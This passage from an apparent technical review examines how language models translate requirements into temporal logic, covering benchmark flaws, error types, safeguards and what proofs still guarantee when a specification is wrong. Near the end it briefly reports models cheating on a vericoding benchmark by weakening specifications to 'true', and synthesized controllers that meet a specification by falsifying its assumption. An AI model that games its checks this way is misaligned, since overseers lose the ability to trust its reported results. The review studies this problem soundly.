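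- In VLTL-Bench, taking a photo of a motorcycle "must keep holding until" a traffic light changes to red infinitely often. The reference is photo U G F red. But G F red is either true from the start or never true, so the until has nothing to wait for. The formula is equivalent to G F red and doesn't require a photo at all.

Saha and colleagues audited four data sets in September 2026, including versions of the nl2spec sentences and the places-and-objects commands. They removed 18 pairs, or 5.7%, because the reference formula was wrong, was trivial or changed meaning on finite traces. Reference formulas in two first-order logic benchmarks also have recurring errors, including missing information and quantifiers with the wrong scope, according to *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026).

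### Sentences with several right answers

Even a careful reference formula covers only one reading of an ambiguous sentence. The audit by Saha and colleagues gives the example "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there." If a and b stand for AP1 and AP2, F(a ∧ F G b) is enough on a loose reading. On a strict reading, "first" also forbids visiting b before a, which adds the condition (¬b) U a. The trace {b} {a} {b} … satisfies the loose formula but not the strict one. The data set consistently takes the loose reading, while Saha and colleagues argue for the strict one because whoever wrote the sentence must have had a reason to include "first".

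They removed all sentences for which this choice matters, 60 of the 193 in two data sets. One of these, a synthetic set built from eight patterns, lost nearly half of its sentences. The last column below is calculated from the published scores for the full and reduced sets.

| Method (September 2026) | All 95 sentences | 49 clear sentences | 46 ambiguous sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with five examples | 76.5% | 97.4% | about 54% |
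| NeuroSTAR | 75.8% | 100% | about 50% |
| AdaRule | 78.9% | 81.6% | about 76% |

On the ambiguous sentences, ordinary prompting and NeuroSTAR matched the reference about half the time, roughly the rate expected from choosing between two readings at random. AdaRule first extracts guidelines from training pairs, so it could learn which reading the data set prefers. This gave it the highest score overall, although it scored lowest of the three on sentences with a clear meaning. Saha and colleagues were evaluating their own system and also decided which sentences were ambiguous, but the gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

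The same problem affects the 44% accuracy that Cosler and colleagues reported in 2023 for Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. They had asked experts for difficult sentences and accepted only the reading that the expert had in mind. A fairer test could list every acceptable formula or let the translator return more than one. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* takes the second approach. Its method works out the possible grammatical structures of a sentence, turns each into a formula, merges duplicates and scores the remaining candidates for plausibility. This catches only grammatical ambiguity. "First go to AP1" has the same structure whether "first" is strict or loose, so somebody would still have to notice that both readings are possible.

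### Training on the test data

A model can also score well because its training data included the test answers. Saha and colleagues found that 76 of the 100 test pairs in one data set also appeared, word for word, in the training portion. A system that stores its training examples could look these up.

It is harder to determine whether general-purpose models have seen the benchmarks. VLTL-Bench has been public since July 2025, and Bayat and colleagues have also put their benchmark online, so later models may have trained on either. Neither Bayat and colleagues nor Schön and colleagues report checking for this. The retest of VLTL-Bench suggests that any benefit was limited, since models released well after it still failed on at least 10 of the 42 sentences. The rise from 48% to 74% on the coloured regions is harder to interpret, because Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than the model that Bayat and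 colleagues tested and could have trained on their data. Researchers could easily test for memorization with new random formulas, since Spot can generate any number of them. If a model scored lower on a new set of equal complexity, memorization would be the likely reason.

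## What do language models get wrong, and which safeguards help?

Many translation systems automatically check each formula before returning it, but most wrong formulas pass the usual checks. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah report that 86% of their system's outputs were well-formed formulas that some traces satisfy and others violate, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula. About two thirds of the formulas that passed the checks therefore meant something different from the reference.

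### Three studies of wrong formulas

In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models translate sentences into LTL, recognize well-formed formulas and judge traces. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues collected requirements from the aerospace industry. These requirements are about three times as long as typical benchmark sentences and more deeply nested. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* records why its graders rejected each wrong formula.

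| | Danso and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Newcomb and Ochoa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 447 sentences from the 2022 survey and textbooks | 112 requirements for two spacecraft systems | 15 requirements from software documents |
| Models | seven, mostly from 2024 or earlier | GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | six from 2025 |
| Who chose the propositions | the researchers | the model | the model |
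| Grading | equivalence check with NuSMV, a model checker | two experts | manual review |
| Correct formulas | 24% on average | 44% and 35% | 63–83% |

The models in the first two studies are old, and newer ones score much higher on other benchmarks. The 24% is probably too low even for these older models. The appendix by Danso and colleagues lists about twice as many answers as test sentences for Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. NuSMV couldn't compare roughly half of these answers with the reference, because they were malformed or used the wrong propositions. The team says it excludes such answers, but the percentages for these two models evidently include them. When they are excluded, the published counts give 47% across all models.

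The team also compared three prompts. A minimal prompt only listed the operators, a detailed one added a grammar and definitions, and a third asked the model to complete a Python program, in which G(r → F b) becomes a nested expression built from "Always", "LImplies" and "Eventually". Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team counts among the strongest models it tested, got 61–64% right with the Python prompt. The team tested them only with that prompt, so these scores don't show that Python helped. Only two models were tested with all three prompts, and the table gives their accuracy on the answers that NuSMV could compare.

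| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Python prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 43% | 57% | 63% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 45% | 47% |

Python seems to have helped Claude Sonnet but made little difference to Gemini 1.5 Flash. Some of the benefit may have come from better definitions, because the detailed prompt defines almost every operator in words but omits "until", which the Python program includes code for.

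In a follow-up, Danso and colleagues tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 56 security requirements, such as rules about when users must log in again. It got 38–59% right when given the propositions and 40–47% when it had to find them. These figures are very rough, since the percentages imply that the team could compare only 32 to 36 of the 56 formulas.

### The errors, with examples

| Error | Requirement | Wrong formula | Reference or suitable formula |
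|---|---|---|---|
| Missing eventually | In navigation mode, the output will be set to one of four computations | G(mode → output) | G(mode → F output) |
| G instead of F | No message is left undelivered | G delivered | G(message → F delivered) |
| Wrong scope | No request remains ungranted | G(request → F G granted) | G(request → F granted) |
| Omitted condition | Every message is eventually delivered | G F delivered | G(message → F delivered) |
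| Omitted party | Only the user who started a call can talk, and others can only listen | G(talk → caller) | G((caller → talk) ∧ (¬caller → (listen ∧ ¬talk))) |
| Reversed implication | Manual override is allowed except during EMCON and HERO | G((auto ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) → X override) | G(auto → (override ↔ ¬(emcon ∨ hero))) |
| "Unless" as negation | While two navigation modules are in use, report their average unless the system switches to one module or GPS returns | G((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → average) | G(dual → (average U (single ∨ gps))) |
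| Wrong grounding | The sensor must eventually calibrate after detecting an obstacle | G(lane_departure → F driver_override) | G(obstacle → F calibrated) |

GPT-4o produced the wrong formulas for the two navigation requirements, which Ma and colleagues use as examples. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, produced the formulas about messages and requests in *LTLGuard*. The grounding example is an illustration from *NeuroNL2LTL*, in which the formula has the right structure but describes lane departures instead of obstacles. Newcomb and Ochoa print GPT-5 mini's formula for the override requirement but describe the errors for the phone call requirement only in words. They don't print correct formulas for either requirement, so the correct formulas in the table are derived from the requirements' wording.

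EMCON and HERO are military conditions that restrict radio emissions. GPT-5 mini's formula requires the system to permit override in normal conditions but never forbids it under EMCON or HERO. The trace {auto, emcon, override} … satisfies the formula, although it permits override throughout an emission restriction. To rule this out, the formula needs an implication in the other direction, from "override" to the absence of both conditions. Only 5 of the 30 formulas for this requirement were right. For the phone call, only 8 of the 30 were right, and most models covered only the talking or only the listening.

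These two requirements account for 47 of the roughly 115 wrong formulas in the study, so they also strongly affect its error counts. The most common errors were leaving out part of the requirement (32 formulas), choosing propositions badly (29), and using logic that can make a formula true when the system violates the requirement (23). Eighteen formulas lacked a temporal operator. A formula could have several of these errors.

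Poorly chosen propositions can cause errors even when the formula looks right. Some language models defined "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" as two separate propositions. A model checker treats these as independent unless the system model links them, so it may consider states in which the connection both succeeds and fails.

In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 wrong formulas that had passed the automatic checks. The most common error, found in 41 formulas, was wrong operator scope, as in (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). The trace {p, q} {} … violates the first formula and satisfies the second. Another 28 confused until with weak until or release, and 26 had the wrong propositions or linked them to the wrong things in the system. GPT-4o identified 98.5% of the propositions in the aerospace requirements but got more than half of the formulas wrong, mostly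 because it misread the timing or flattened nested conditions.

Some of the answers marked wrong may be better than the reference. GPT-4o's formula for the "unless" requirement requires the average whenever both modules are in use and neither exception applies. The reference formula requires that, once both modules are in use, the average continue until an exception occurs. Because it uses a plain until, it also requires an exception to occur eventually, so a system that used both modules forever with no exception and always reported the correct average would violate it. Nothing in the original requirement implies that an exception must occur, so the experts seem to have made the weak-until mistake from the human surveys.

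Whether GPT-4o was wrong to omit "eventually" is also debatable. The requirement doesn't contain the word. Ma and colleagues added the operator F ("eventually") because the system may need time to choose a computation, and GPT-4o could hardly have inferred that from the requirement.

In the data from Danso and colleagues, wrong formulas are more often too weak than too strong. On average, about 10% of the formulas were too weak and 7% were too strong. The team calls this a tendency to over-specify, but by its own definitions it is a tendency to under-specify. The difference is clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a sample of the survey sentences. With no examples in the prompt, 14 of its 29 wrong formulas were too weak, 4 were too strong, and 11 were neither.

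### Do models share human misconceptions?

None of these studies used the code book from *Little Tricky Logic* to sort the models' formulas, so only a rough comparison is possible. Danso and colleagues gave models sentences from that survey but described the errors in the resulting formulas in general terms. Applying the code book to those formulas would be easy, and the result would be much more informative than the evidence so far.

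Models and people both leave out temporal operators and confuse until with weak until. Leaving out "always" seems to account for a smaller share of models' errors. Missing temporal operators of any kind affected about 16% of the wrong model formulas that Newcomb and Ochoa found, while a missing "always" alone affected about a third in the largest student group of the 2022 survey. But the graders of the model formulas may have overlooked this error, as they seem to have done for their easiest requirement.

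With the Python prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 98–100% of traces correctly but wrote only 61–64% of formulas correctly. The researchers in the human survey showed a similar gap between understanding the operators and using them. However, the Python prompt contained code for evaluating a formula on a trace, so the model may have simply followed or run this code.

Other errors look less like the ones people make. Without any help, Qwen2.5-14B correctly translated three of six sentences with the structure "Every request is eventually granted." In the other three, about messages, orders and tasks, it left out the triggering condition. A different noun would probably not confuse people who understood the sentence about requests, although the surveys did not test this. Models also tended to wrongly reject traces that satisfy a formula more often than they wrongly accepted traces that violate it,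 while students had more trouble with violating traces.

Models and people can make opposite errors when translating English. In *LTLGuard*, the reference for "After p, always q" is G(p → G q), which requires q to hold from the same moment as p. One of the small models tested wrote G(p → X G q), which requires q only from the next step. The model added an X that the benchmark's author didn't want, whereas Gordon found that people left out an X that the English implied. The human surveys can't show whether models are worse than people at grounding, because the participants were given the propositions.

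### Grammar-forced decoding

A language model writes a formula one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In grammar-forced decoding, a program keeps track of what the grammar allows next and sets the probability of everything else to zero. After "G(", for example, the model can write a proposition, a negation or another temporal operator, but not an arrow. If V is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of a token v in V is

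p′(v) = p(v) / (sum of p(u) over all u in V).

Masking guarantees that each step is grammatical, but it doesn't check whether the formula matches the requirement. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 30% to F, 20% to G, and 50% to tokens that would break the grammar. Masking those tokens raises F to 60% and G to 40%. Their ratio is unchanged, so if G was the right choice, the model is still more likely to pick F.

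*Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) also applies the mask during training. At each step, its system, GraFT, takes the correct formula up to that point, works out which tokens could follow, and calculates the training error over only those tokens, so the network doesn't have to learn to avoid thousands of impossible ones. GraFT chooses from at most 20 tokens at each step, compared with about 32,000 for the same kind of network without the mask.

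With 2,000 training examples, GraFT translated 99–100% of the test sentences in three sets of robot commands. These sets contain only 39, 188 and 142 distinct formulas. GraFT scored far lower when trained on two of the sets and tested on the third.

| Set left out of training | GraFT | NL2TL |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup World | 63% | 60% |
| GLTL | 41% | 23% |
| Navigation | 21% | 15% |

GraFT's lead over NL2TL comes partly from a separate network that finds the propositions, not only from the grammar. On the navigation data, that network was right almost every time, while GPT-4o-mini, which NL2TL can use for this step, was right 84% of the time. An experiment in *NeuroNL2LTL* better isolates the grammar's effect. Removing grammar-forced decoding lowered the share of well-formed formulas from 94% to 87%, but the share that matched the reference fell only from 28% to 25%.

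An ordinary parser checks a formula's grammar perfectly and with almost no computation, so asking a language model to do it is a poor substitute. In tests by Danso and colleagues, the best model and prompt identified well-formed formulas with 84% accuracy. One model rejected a valid formula because of the proposition name "wykepokyro".

### Translating in steps

Ma and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o finds the parts of a requirement easily but assembles them badly. Their system, Req2LTL, has the model build a tree first, and a program turns the tree into a formula:

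1. The model identifies the overall scope. If the sentence gives none, it uses "always".
2. If the requirement applies in a certain operating mode, the model makes the mode the condition of an implication.
3. The model splits the rest at temporal operators and at words such as "and" and "if", until only atomic propositions remain.
4. A program checks the structure of the tree and converts it into LTL with fixed rules.

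For example, suppose that in valid mode, a temperature above 50 must eventually turn on a warning light. The mode and the temperature become nested conditions, "eventually" applies only to the light, and the whole requirement goes inside an "always", giving G(valid → (hot → F light)). The first step adds "always" by default, which prevents the most common mistake in the human surveys but would introduce an error if a requirement applied only to the moment the system starts.

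| Method, using GPT-4o | Correct, of 112 aerospace requirements |
|---|---|
| Direct translation | 43.8% |
| NL2TL, the best of the older methods tested | 65.2% |
| Req2LTL | 88.4% |
| Req2LTL without the tree | 65.2% |
| Req2LTL with the whole tree built at once | 58.9% |
| Req2LTL without the structure check | 84.8% |

Building the whole tree at once worked worse than leaving it out, so the benefit seems to depend on dividing the work into small steps. DeepSeek-V3 improved even more, from 34.8% to 86.6%. This is the largest gain in semantic accuracy from any of these safeguards on industrial requirements, but the team designed the method for this kind of text and tested it on unreleased data. Some of the gain may also come from following the team's preferred readings, such as adding an "eventually" to "will be set".

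According to the team, the 13 remaining errors all came from ambiguous or incomplete requirements. In one, a controller must adjust a vehicle's heading "as soon as possible" after a command. Req2LTL translated this with F, which sets no deadline, while the reference uses X. Engineers who saw the trees as diagrams corrected all 13 formulas within ten minutes. But the team already had reference formulas that showed which ones were wrong, and finding 13 errors among 112 formulas without that help would be much harder.

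### Retrieved examples and conflict checks

*LTLGuard* aims to make small models usable on a company's own computers, so that the company doesn't have to send confidential requirements elsewhere. It stores 137 pairs of sentences and formulas, with placeholders for the propositions. For each new requirement, it finds the stored sentences closest in meaning and adds them to the prompt as examples. It then forces the model to follow the grammar, returns any parsing errors to the model for correction, and checks whether the finished formulas contradict each other.

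The team tested different combinations of components on 70 requirements. The table shows how many formulas had the right meaning as each component was added to the previous ones.

| Setup | Qwen2.5 (14B) | Mistral-Nemo (12B) | Mistral (7B) | Phi-3-mini (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69% | 31% | 7% | 24% |
| Grammar written in the prompt | 34% | 6% | 1% | 11% |
| + grammar-forced decoding | 50% | 27% | 6% | 16% |
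| + retrieved examples | 76% | 67% | 39% | 60% |

Describing the grammar in the prompt made every model worse, and forced decoding only partly made up for this. The retrieved examples helped by far the most. Qwen2.5 gained least from the whole system because it was already fairly good at the task, so large current models might gain even less.

Retrieval works best if the library already contains a similar requirement. On the 36 difficult sentences from nl2spec, Qwen2.5 got 75% right with the full library. Fifteen of these sentences had the same structure as a stored example. Removing the matching examples lowered accuracy to 50%, or 64% if the graders also accepted other plausible readings.

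The examples also determine how a model interprets ambiguous sentences. "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" can mean that at least one of a and b is false or that both are. When the library contained a matching example, Qwen2.5 followed that example's interpretation, and when the team changed the example's formula, the model's translations changed with it. A company could use this to make all its specifications follow the same convention, but a single wrong example could cause the same error in many requirements.

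The conflict check can find errors that no single formula reveals, but its verdict can be right even when a formula is wrong. The team gave the system three requirements that can't all be true: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The system translated them correctly and detected the contradiction. When the second requirement read "no request shall be granted", the model wrote G ¬request, which forbids requests instead of grants. The check still found a contradiction, but it was between the wrong formula and the requirement that some request be made. With "requests are never granted", one version of the system translated each sentence correctly but joined the formulas with "or", which hid the contradiction because only one of them had to be true.

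### Training on a verifier's verdicts

*NeuroNL2LTL* builds the checks into training. Its network, with about 3 billion parameters, takes a requirement and definitions of the propositions and rewrites the requirement in simplified English, such as "always, if p, then eventually, q". A program converts this into LTL, and Spot checks that the formula is satisfiable and non-trivial. If either step fails, a repair program tries small corrections.

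The network first learns from about 180,000 pairs of requirements and translations, then generates several answers to each requirement and learns to favour those with a higher reward R:

R = α · (1 if the text parses) + β · (1 if the formula is satisfiable and non-trivial) − γ · (cost of repairs)

The weights α, β and γ set how much each part of the reward counts. No part depends on what the requirement means. A network that output F p ("eventually, p") for every requirement would get the full reward, because the formula parses, needs no repair, and is neither impossible nor always true. The earlier training on correct translations presumably keeps the network from doing this.

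Even so, the reward stage raised the share of formulas that match the reference from 18% to 28%. Some of this increase comes from a rise in the share of outputs that pass the checks, from about 73% to 86%, since a formula that fails them can't match a reference that passes. If the accuracy of the passing formulas had stayed the same, this rise would have brought the matches to just under 22%. The rest of the gain is harder to explain. The ablation removes the reward stage, so it doesn't show whether the same amount of ordinary extra training would have worked as well.

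Quansah and Bonnah state that the checks catch 28% of the wrong translations, which doesn't fit their other figures. If 72% of all outputs are wrong and 14% of all outputs fail the checks, the checks catch at most about 19% of the errors. The 28% figure may include formulas that the system later repaired.

Repaired formulas matched the reference 18% of the time, compared with 29% for formulas that needed no repair. A system could therefore treat a repair as a warning and send repaired formulas to a person first.

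Accuracy is low partly because the benchmark is difficult, with formulas nested up to 22 levels deep. The 56 security requirements on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 38–59% come from the same data set. That sample is too small and selective for a direct comparison, but it suggests that a newer general-purpose model can do at least as well without this training.

### Agreement between repeated answers

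Asking a model to translate the same requirement several times is an easy way to detect uncertainty, since formulas with different meanings can't all be right. Agreement is weaker evidence that the translation is correct, because a model can make the same mistake each time.

In the study by Newcomb and Ochoa, four of the six models never gave a correct formula for the override requirement in five attempts, and three never gave one for the phone call requirement. The researchers describe the same kinds of mistakes recurring across models, so asking a second model would not reliably reveal them.

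The researchers' measure of consistency did not track accuracy. Only 37% of the pairs of answers from GPT-5.2, the most accurate model, agreed, compared with 62% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was right 75% of the time. But the researchers counted two formulas as agreeing only if they had the same structure, ignoring brackets and the names of propositions, so equivalent formulas written in different forms counted as disagreement. Grouping the answers with an equivalence test would be fairer. These averages also can't show whether the requirements on which a model agrees with itself are the ones it gets right, which would be more useful to know.

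### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a model's uncertainty into a guarantee about its long-run success rate. A simple version works like this:

1. Collect n requirements with known correct answers and ask the model about each one several times.
2. Give each requirement a score of 1 minus the share of the model's answers that were correct.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from low to high, and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
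4. For a new requirement, keep every answer whose score, calculated from its own share, is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 requirements and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If that score is 0.8, the method keeps any answer the model gives at least 20% of the time. If the model gives F in 90% of its attempts and G in 10%, only F remains. If the split is 70% to 30%, both remain and the system has to ask somebody. The remaining answers include the right one with at least 95% probability, provided that the new requirement comes from the same source as the 99.

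*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) applies this idea to LTL. It builds a formula by putting a series of smaller questions to GPT-4o, uses DeepSeek v3 as an auxiliary model, and prompts the user for help when its uncertainty is too high. Its experiments confirmed the guaranteed success rates. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) combines a selective form of conformal prediction with semantic verification.

The guarantee covers the average success rate over many requirements, not the correctness of each formula. If 90 of 100 requirements are simple and the system gets all of them right, it can get half of the 10 difficult ones wrong and still have a 95% success rate. Engineers who need a proof about one difficult requirement can't assume that its formula has a 95% chance of being right.

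The requirements used for calibration also have to resemble the new ones. *ConformalNL2LTL* still had satisfactory success rates on unfamiliar kinds of tasks and needed little help from users, but its guarantee may not hold for those tasks. A company that calibrates the system on robot commands and then uses it for brake controllers can't rely on the guaranteed success rate.

When several answers remain, the final formula is right only if the user picks the right one. The guarantee also depends on the calibration formulas being correct. If the experts who wrote them forgot an "always" or used "until" where they needed "weak until", the method will treat the same error in a new formula as a correct translation.

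## What does a proof still guarantee when the specification is wrong?

Even with good safeguards, some wrong formulas will reach a model checker or a synthesizer. A proof of a wrong formula can still be very useful, or it can be useless, depending on how the formula differs from the intent and whether the system ever does anything that the formula wrongly allows.

### When a proof carries over

Let φ be the written formula, ψ the intended property, and S the set of traces that the system can produce. A model checker proves that every trace in S satisfies φ. The author wanted every trace in S to satisfy ψ. The proof carries over exactly when

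S ∩ L(φ) ⊆ L(ψ),

which means that every trace of the system that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ. If this condition holds, any trace of the system satisfies φ by the proof and therefore ψ as well. If it fails, the system has a trace that satisfies φ and breaks the intent.

When φ is too strong, L(φ) lies inside L(ψ), so the condition holds for every system. But a monitor raises false alarms, a model checker rejects acceptable designs, and a synthesizer may report that no controller exists. These problems draw attention to the formula, whereas lost behaviour is easier to miss. For example, if the author wanted red on in exactly one state but wrote r ∧ X G ¬r, a synthesizer will build a panel that always lights red in the first state. Perhaps nobody will notice that the formula rules out lighting red in a later state instead, which would have been just as acceptable.

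When φ is too weak, the condition depends on S. The robot in the epoxy example was lucky that its route avoided the epoxy. The proof alone can't show whether a system is lucky in this way, and finding out would require checking the system against ψ, which nobody has written down.

### Counting the histories that a formula lets through

A small example shows how many histories a weak formula can accept. Suppose red can be on only in the first four states. The light then has 2⁴ = 16 possible histories, and four of them have red on in exactly one state. The table shows how many of the 16 histories are accepted by each of the five formulas compared at the start and by the wrong answers that Prasad and colleagues reused in their experiment. Two of those answers have no row because each accepts the same subset of the 16 histories as a formula already listed.

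| Formula | Histories accepted | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|---|
| (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r), the right one | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| G(r → X G ¬r) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| F r ∧ (r → X G ¬r) | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| F(r ∧ X G ¬r) | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| X((F r) U (G ¬r)) | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| F X r | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| r ∧ F G ¬r | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| r ∧ X G ¬r | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| F r → G ¬r | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (¬r) U (r ∧ G ¬r) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The common wrong answer F(r ∧ X G ¬r) accepts every history except the one where red never comes on, so 11 of the 15 histories it accepts break the intent. G(r → X G ¬r) is also too weak, but a proof of it guarantees much more. It rules out 11 of the 12 unintended histories, leaving only the one where red never comes on. A proof of X((F r) U (G ¬r)) rules out none of them, since it only requires red to stay off from some point onward.

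The gap between these formulas grows with the length of the window. If red can be on in any of the first ten states, F(r ∧ X G ¬r) accepts 1,023 histories, of which ten are intended. G(r → X G ¬r) accepts 11, and still only one of them is unintended.

*A Metric for Linear Temporal Logic* (Íncer Romeo, Lohstroh and colleagues, 2018) turns such counts into a general measure. The size of a formula is the share of all traces that satisfy it, with every trace weighted equally, and the distance between two formulas is the share of traces on which they disagree. On infinite traces, this weighting amounts to tossing a coin for each proposition at each moment. A random light comes on infinitely often with probability one, so "exactly one red state" and F(r ∧ X G ¬r) both have size zero, as does a contradiction, and the distance between any two of them is also zero. The formulas r U b and r W b differ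 only on traces where red stays on forever and blue never comes on. Such traces have probability zero, so both formulas have the same size, 2/3, and the distance between them is zero. The measure therefore can't detect the confusion of until with weak until, one of the most common misreadings in the surveys.

Counting only traces of limited length avoids this problem. *ACoRe* (2023), a tool that repairs conflicting requirements, estimates how many such traces satisfy a formula and uses the result to measure how similar a repair is to the original specification. This similarity is desirable only if the original specification was close to what its author meant.

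### From counts to probabilities

A real system doesn't pick its histories at random from a list. Let P be the probability of an event over the runs that the system actually produces. The runs that satisfy φ either satisfy ψ as well or break it, so

P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

Since P(ψ) is at least P(φ and ψ), it follows that

P(ψ) ≥ P(φ) − P(φ and not ψ).

If a learned controller satisfies the written formula in 99% of its runs, and 2% of its runs satisfy the formula but break the intent, then it meets the intent in at least 97% of its runs. A full proof guarantees that every run satisfies the formula. The bound then becomes exact, and the only remaining risk is from runs that satisfy the formula but break the intent.

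That term depends on the system as much as on the formula. Suppose an engineer wants a lift to answer every call but forgets the "always" and writes call → F arrive, which covers only a call in the first state. An ordinary lift that answers every call satisfies both versions, so the last term is zero and the mistake does no harm. But if a synthesizer builds the controller from the wrong formula and minimizes movement, the lift answers a call present at the start and ignores all later ones. If somebody makes a later call in 99% of runs, the last term is 99%, although the formula and the intent have not changed.

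An optimizer will choose behaviour in the gap between φ and ψ whenever that behaviour scores better on its objective, while a human designer who has the intent in mind usually won't. A weak specification that worked well for checking hand-written designs can therefore become dangerous when a tool generates designs from it. Language models already weaken specifications to make them easier to satisfy. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests whether models can write programs together with correctness proofs, lists a cheating strategy in which the model replaces the required result with "true", so that any program passes. The benchmark's software has to block such edits. Changing the specification is cruder than exploiting an existing error in it, but the incentive is the same.

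Errors in the formula and errors in the system can also have a common source. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined cases in which a model-written specification let an incorrect program pass verification. The specification had adopted the program's faulty behaviour in more than half of these cases for all three models tested, and in 82% for GPT-5.5. In the remaining cases, the specification was only too weak. A specification written with the code in view is thus most likely to be wrong where the code is wrong, so the last term is larger than the two separate error rates would suggest.

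### How errors add up over many requirements

Real projects have many requirements. If each of 20 formulas has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 83%, the best model's rate in the study by Newcomb and Ochoa, it would be about 2%. For a 95% chance that all 20 are right, each formula would need a 99.7% chance of being right.

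Errors are probably not independent. An author who misunderstands "until" will misuse it repeatedly, and half of one student group in *Little Tricky Logic* had the same wrong idea about it. One badly defined proposition damages every formula that contains it, and a wrong example in a translator's library can damage every formula modelled on it. The three cases below all have 95% accuracy per formula, or an average of one wrong formula in 20.

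| How the errors fall | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|
| Independently | 36% |
| One author in ten has a misconception and gets half of the formulas wrong | about 90% |
| Every project has exactly one wrong formula | 0% |

In the second case, most projects have no errors, but a project with the wrong author has about ten, many of the same kind. A reviewer who knows this and finds one formula with a missing "always" should reread every other formula from the same source.

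The 36% may also be too pessimistic an estimate for the specification as a whole, because two wrong formulas can compensate for each other. F(r ∧ X G ¬r) and G(r → X G ¬r) are both too weak as translations of "exactly one red state", but a system that satisfies both has exactly one, because the first formula requires at least one red state and the second allows at most one. And when a model checker verifies requirements one at a time, a wrong formula doesn't invalidate the other 19 proofs unless it is an assumption that all the proofs share.

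### Assumptions work the other way round

Most systems can meet their requirements only if their environment behaves as expected. Engineers therefore write specifications of the form A → B, where A is an assumption about the environment and B is the guarantee. A proof of A → B shows that B holds in every run in which A holds. It guarantees B in practice only if every trace of the real environment satisfies A.

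The safe direction of implication is therefore opposite for guarantees and assumptions. According to *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), a guarantee must imply the intent, and an assumption must follow from it.

| | Formula too weak | Formula too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | violations pass unnoticed | false alarms, lost behaviour or no controller |
| Assumption | false alarms or no controller | no guarantee in situations that really occur |

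Whether a mistake goes unnoticed can thus depend on whether it is in a guarantee or an assumption. Leaving out an "always" makes a formula weaker. In a guarantee, this is the dangerous error discussed above. In an assumption, it forces the system to cope with more environments than necessary, and the engineer will probably notice when the proof fails. An extra "always", as in (G r) U b, is relatively harmless in a guarantee, but it can make an assumption so strong that no real case satisfies it, without any warning to the engineer.

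Acar and Goldweber choose between machine translations by considering whether an error would make the formula too strong or too weak. A language model proposes several formulas for a sentence, and a solver orders them from strong to weak. To choose a guarantee, the method starts from a strong candidate and moves to weaker ones, asking a language model at each step whether the extra cases that the weaker formula allows still meet the requirement. Only a mistaken "yes" can let violations through, because a mistaken "no" leaves the formula stronger than necessary.

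They tested this on security properties from Amazon Web Services, which are not temporal. Experts found the chosen formula safe to enforce in all 20 cases, though with so few cases its true failure rate could still be above 10%. The most common formula was unsafe in five cases, and the answer a model picked as its most consistent was unsafe in two. In a further 152 statements, the researchers inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged and confirmed three unsafe choices.

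An assumption can also be computed instead of written by hand. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) start from a specification that no controller can meet and look for an assumption, as weak as possible, that makes it realizable. The result describes what the controller needs from its environment, but someone still has to examine the actual environment to find out whether the assumption holds.

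### A controller that wins by making its assumption false

An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so a system that can influence the environment can satisfy A → B by making A false.

Suppose a robot carries parcels to a storeroom, where a person has to come in and unload it. The engineer assumes that somebody enters again and again, and requires that the robot deliver again and again:

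G F enter → G F deliver

A robot could drive to the door and hold it shut forever. Nobody could then enter, so the assumption would be false, the implication would be true, and the robot would meet its specification without delivering a parcel. A model checker would verify this robot, and a synthesizer may well produce it, since holding a door shut needs a simpler controller than delivering parcels.

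The obvious repairs also have problems. Requiring both G F enter and G F deliver is unrealizable, because the robot can't force anybody to come. Adding G F ¬hold makes the robot let go of the door again and again, but if a person needs two moments to get through, the robot can satisfy the formula by letting go for one moment at a time, and nobody gets through.

This has happened with real tools. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a robot that has to move back and forth through a small maze, on the assumption that a second robot keeps visiting its own two target cells. The synthesis tool slugs produced a controller that sometimes drives into one of those cells and stays there forever. The paper reports that synthesis tools regularly produce such controllers. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016), a forklift sometimes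 stopped, and the engineers traced this to an assumption that the controller could force its environment to violate. Some tools can test for such assumptions in advance.

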